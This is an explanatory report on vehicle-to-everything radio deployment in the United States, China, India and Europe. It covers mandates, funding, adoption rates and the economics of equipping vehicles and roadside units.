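The targets for vehicles are far more modest than those for roads. Eight passenger models would be enough to meet the last target. If each sold 200,000 a year from 2032, about 3% of American vehicles would have radios by the end of 2036, and fewer than one encounter in 1,000 would be between two equipped vehicles. With V2V still so rare, most of the benefit would have to come from roadside units, whose signals about 97% of vehicles could not receive. Heavy vehicles and add-on devices would raise the share of equipped vehicles a little.

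None of these targets is binding, and the plan came with no dedicated funding. The U.S. Department of Transportation counted about $200 million in active grant projects, including some from earlier programmes. According to ITS America, a trade association for transport technology, programmes for deploying technology received 0.10% of the surface transport money in the 2021 infrastructure law.

### Where the plan stands in late 2026

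The U.S. Department of Transportation does not appear to have published a count of equipped intersections to compare with the 2028 target. Its V2X Accelerator, a grant programme for large deployments, is still running. A department presentation lists $24 million for a site led by the Texas A&M Transportation Institute and a schedule with new phases starting in spring 2026 and spring 2027 and work continuing to 2032 or later. According to *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone*, from the department's office for transport technology (ITS JPO), the department also offers up to $5 million for prototypes of cooperative automated driving. Each prototype must use a vehicle supplied by a carmaker, and proposals were due by 28 September 2026.

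The department's broader policy has moved away from V2X. The term does not appear in its August 2026 road safety strategy, which mentions "communication tools" only in general terms and instead recommends traffic signals that use lidar to adjust their timing. The strategy also favours standards that specify a safety outcome over standards that specify equipment, which makes a new V2V mandate less likely. An examiner can test automatic brakes with one car and a dummy, but a V2V radio can prevent a collision in that test only if the dummy also has a radio.

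In September, the U.S. Department of Transportation announced a separate strategy for automated vehicles. *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* lists "interoperable corridors" among its four objectives, but Fischer (2026) notes in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* that the strategy is guidance and creates no new obligations. In November, the department offered $20 million for projects that share data along highways and agreed to cover up to the full cost of a project, according to FleetOwner's *DOT directs $20 million to launch Great American Digital Corridors program* (2026). This data can warn drivers of roadworks and congestion, but sharing it does not require direct messages between vehicles.

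Longer-term funding depends on Congress. In June, Chace told a Senate subcommittee that the existing surface transport authorizations would expire in September (*The Need for Speed*, 2026). Meeting the 2028 target, now two years away, depends mainly on states and cities, which own the signals and would have to maintain the radios.

### China: many roadside units, few equipped cars

China has relied more on roadside equipment. In July 2024 five ministries named 20 pilot cities for "vehicle-road-cloud integration", in which vehicles, roadside sensors and central computers exchange data. *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X* ("Will future vehicles have to carry C-V2X?"), an article by 范 (2026) in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, reports over 11,000 roadside units nationwide by early 2026. Even if all of them were in the pilot cities, each city would have only about 550 on average, while a large Chinese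 city has thousands of junctions. Coverage is denser in some districts, such as Yizhuang in Beijing, where the system spans 60 square kilometres.

Far fewer cars can use the units. In the first half of 2026, carmakers delivered 344,000 passenger cars in China with C-V2X as standard, or 4.03% of the total. That was 13.6% more than a year earlier. If deliveries kept growing at that rate in a market of constant size, it would take about 20 years for half of new cars to have the radio. China has roughly 350 million cars, so adding equipped cars at the current pace of about 700,000 a year raises their share of all cars by about 0.2 percentage points annually.

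Commercial vehicles may get radios sooner. In July 2026 the transport ministry published a draft compulsory national standard for their safe operation. Starting 25 months after the standard takes effect, every new commercial coach, lorry and tractor unit would need a factory-fitted LTE-V2X radio for direct messages. These vehicles cover long distances, so they would make up a larger share of traffic than of the fleet.

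For ordinary cars, China so far uses incentives. The 2027 edition of C-NCAP, the country's car-safety rating programme, tightens three existing C-V2X tests and adds three more. They cover situations such as a crossing car hidden from view and a high-speed approach to a vehicle ahead. A carmaker can therefore improve a car's rating by fitting a radio, even while hardly any other cars have one. An unnamed industry source told 范 that officials had also begun work on a general requirement, with dozens of organisations in the working group. 范's article gives no timetable, and the requirement could still change or stall.

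China does not yet require all new cars to have V2X radios, although some Indian documents state that it already has a mandate. In its reply to a consultation by the telecoms regulator, *Regulatory Framework for Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Communication*, ARAI, India's main vehicle-testing organisation, writes that China and South Korea "have both mandated LTE-V2X". ARAI was answering a question about which radio technology India should prescribe. China has chosen LTE-V2X for direct messages, so a company that installs a radio for them must use that kind. But China's C-V2X standards for vehicles are recommendations, and carmakers can sell cars without the technology. The July document is a draft and covers only commercial vehicles. The fitting rate of 4% also shows that no requirement for all new cars is in force.

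Installed radios do not always affect how a car drives. Li Keqiang, a Tsinghua University engineer who leads much of the Chinese work, said in October 2026 that he expected functions using the shared data to reach drivers through apps and dashboard displays by the end of the year. He expected carmakers to connect these functions to automated driving systems in 2027.

### India: a radio on every new motorcycle

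India has proposed the broadest requirement of the three countries. According to IANS's *Centre proposes smart safety system for vehicles to prevent collisions* (2026), the road transport ministry published a draft rule on 3 August 2026. From October 2027, any new vehicle that has V2V would have to meet AIS-230, an Indian standard that uses C-V2X. From October 2028, every new vehicle, from motorcycles and three-wheelers to cars, buses and lorries, would need V2V that meets the standard. Deccan Chronicle's *Centre Proposes Mandatory V2V Safety Tech for All New Vehicles* lists the initial functions as warnings of emergency braking, a possible collision ahead, a driver going the wrong way and an approaching emergency vehicle.

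The ministry allowed 30 days for comments before it would issue a final rule. In late October, 范 still described the Indian requirement as a plan that would make India the first country with a large-scale mandate if it went ahead.

The p² calculation shows why the ministry included two-wheelers, which make up roughly three quarters of India's registered vehicles. Without them, the equipped share could never rise much above 25%, and at most about 6% of encounters would involve two equipped vehicles. Two-wheeler riders also need protection most. India recorded 172,890 road deaths in 2023, and two-wheelers accounted for 44.8% of them and pedestrians for 20.4%, according to SIAM, the association of Indian carmakers.

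Two-wheelers are also the hardest vehicles to warn about. ARAI notes that engineers designed status messages for enclosed vehicles that keep to lanes, whereas India has 210 million registered two-wheelers. A motorcycle may pass within a metre of a car many times in one trip. Software that relies on satellite positions cannot reliably tell such a pass from an impending collision, so it must warn either far too often or too late to be useful.

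Policy Circle's *Vehicle-to-vehicle communication faces an India road test* objects mainly that the ministry has not published any measurements of false warnings or drivers' responses on Indian roads. The article also criticises the lack of estimates for the cost per vehicle, the expected reduction in crashes and the equipped share at which the benefits would become substantial. The cheapest vehicles would have the largest percentage increase in price. If a unit cost 5,000 rupees, for example, it would add 0.5% to the price of a million-rupee car but over 6% to that of an 80,000-rupee motorcycle. Policy Circle proposes trials with buses, lorries and ambulances first, to be completed by October 2028.

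Industry groups disagree about how quickly to proceed. 5GAA (2026), which promotes C-V2X, supports a mandate from October 2028 but wants it phased in. New vehicle designs could have an earlier deadline than models already in production, and two-wheelers could have a later one. 5GAA also asks the ministry to clarify its rules for add-on units, which could equip some vehicles already on the road. It points out that AIS-230 was still unfinished in late August. Carmakers need the final standard before they can design, test and certify units, so the 2028 date leaves little time.

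SIAM was more sceptical even before the draft appeared. It asked for a cost-benefit analysis and field trials, and argued that V2X should be used only where existing technology falls short. It judged that driver assistance, navigation apps and electronic toll tags could handle seven of the 15 proposed uses without V2X. Two of these, the emergency braking and forward collision warnings, are among the first functions planned under AIS-230.

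The carmakers are right about many forward collisions but wrong about the emergency brake light, which can warn of a car that the following vehicle's sensors cannot yet detect. Driver assistance is also much less common on motorcycles than on cars. But neither point proves that a motorcycle's radio would produce usable warnings. A trial in Indian traffic could settle that question before the ministry requires tens of millions of these radios.

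### Europe and its carmakers

The European Union does not require V2X in cars. In 2019 member states rejected rules that would have favoured ITS-G5, and carmakers can still choose between the two radio families. Volkswagen has fitted ITS-G5 radios to mass-market cars since the eighth-generation Golf, which went on sale in late 2019, so Europe had ordinary cars that could warn each other years before the United States set its final rules for C-V2X. But 范 reports that Volkswagen, Audi, BMW and Mercedes-Benz now favour C-V2X for the future. If they switch, new cars will need both radios to exchange direct messages with the older Volkswagens. According to SIAM, Euro NCAP has also begun to reward road-condition warnings sent over the mobile network, which suit carmakers that already include a mobile connection and don't want to add a direct radio.

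### The first buyer's loss

An owner's benefit from a V2V radio depends on how many other vehicles have one. NHTSA's estimated savings of $55 billion to $74 billion a year, spread over 284 million vehicles, would be $194 to $261 per vehicle if every vehicle had a radio. If only 1% of vehicles have one, an owner gains 1% of that, or $2 to $3 a year. Over 15 years that is about $29 to $39, against a cost of $135 to $301. The equipped share would have to average between about 3% and 10% over the vehicle's life for the radio to pay for itself.

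These figures overstate the benefit of V2V, because automatic brakes now provide part of what NHTSA expected from it. Some of the savings from a prevented crash also go to insurers, employers and public services rather than the vehicle's owner. And each new radio helps the owners of existing ones, who pay the new buyer nothing. A radio can therefore be worth its price to road users as a whole but not to the person who buys it.

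Carmakers face the same problem. Fan Ju, an executive at a Chinese company that sells C-V2X equipment, told 范 that some carmakers think a large screen sells more cars than C-V2X does. He says fitting a radio has become very cheap, though he has an interest in saying so. SIAM also reports that buyers elsewhere have been less willing to pay for V2X than for sensor-based assistance.

Evidence that might change their minds is hard to collect. Ramfos, of an American partnership of transport organisations, told AASHTO Journal that measuring the benefits of V2X requires many equipped vehicles. Governments therefore have to commit money before they can measure those benefits, or rely on simulations and small trials like those described earlier.

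A large fleet, such as a robotaxi company's, can avoid much of the problem if every vehicle is equipped. The company keeps the benefits of every exchange between its vehicles, which meet often because they work in the same districts. Messages can also travel over the mobile network, to which many cars are already connected. At ITS America's 2026 conference, ITS JPO demonstrated a system that combined direct and network messages from several companies. It could reach more vehicles than direct radio alone, though not always fast enough for the most urgent warnings.

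### Should the public pay for roadside units?

Supporters of public funding can fairly argue that robotaxis are the wrong comparison, because only a few thousand operate in a national fleet of 284 million vehicles and most people will probably keep driving themselves for many years. These drivers do not have lidar or software that slows down for every blind corner. A roadside unit can warn them about a pedestrian who carries no transmitter, and its benefit to each equipped car does not depend on how many others are equipped. If carmakers and buyers will not pay for benefits that go to other people, a road authority is the obvious body to pay, as it does for traffic lights.

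The evidence for this argument is weaker than its reasoning. *Saving Lives with Connectivity* cites an estimate that pedestrian warnings in a Tampa, Florida, pilot prevented 21 potential crashes. That estimate rests on judgements about what might have happened, not on a reduction in recorded crashes. Zhao and colleagues note that planners choose sites using models that take a unit's benefit to communication or perception as an input. Their own result of about seven percentage points of detection accuracy could be used in such a model, but it does not establish how many crashes a unit would prevent.

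Opponents can point to Waymo's record of 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections in 271 million driverless miles. If onboard sensing can achieve that, a city might do better to wait for such systems to become cheaper and spread to ordinary cars. A car carries its sensors to every junction it reaches, whereas a roadside unit covers only one and needs continuing power, repairs and security updates. Public equipment can also become obsolete before many drivers have used it, as happened with DSRC. SIAM claims that the boom in self-driving cars is reducing China's need for V2X, although the Chinese government is still expanding its programme.

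The money also has other uses at the same junction. A lidar that helps the signal respond to traffic benefits everyone who passes, with or without a radio. But once a city has installed the lidar, adding a transmitter costs much less than building a complete roadside unit.

The value of a unit depends heavily on its location. Suppose a unit with sensors costs $10,000 a year to own and run, an injury crash costs society $150,000, and the unit prevents half of the two-vehicle crashes in which at least one driver can receive its warnings. At a junction with two such crashes a year, the unit pays for itself when 3.4% of vehicles are equipped. At a junction with one every three years, about 23% must be equipped. These costs are invented, but the contrast suggests that a city should begin with its most dangerous junctions rather than aim to equip a fixed proportion of all signals.

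The American plan sets such a proportion, but it schedules much of the spending before the national report on costs and benefits, including maintenance. The plan calls for three cost-benefit case studies by 2028 and the national report between 2029 and 2031. By then, a quarter of the signals in the largest metropolitan areas are supposed to have V2X.

Cities can get some benefit from vehicle-to-everything communication before private drivers buy radios. A city that runs its own buses and ambulances can equip all of them and the junctions on their routes, so signal priority works from the first day. The same units can then send warnings to other vehicles as more drivers get receivers.
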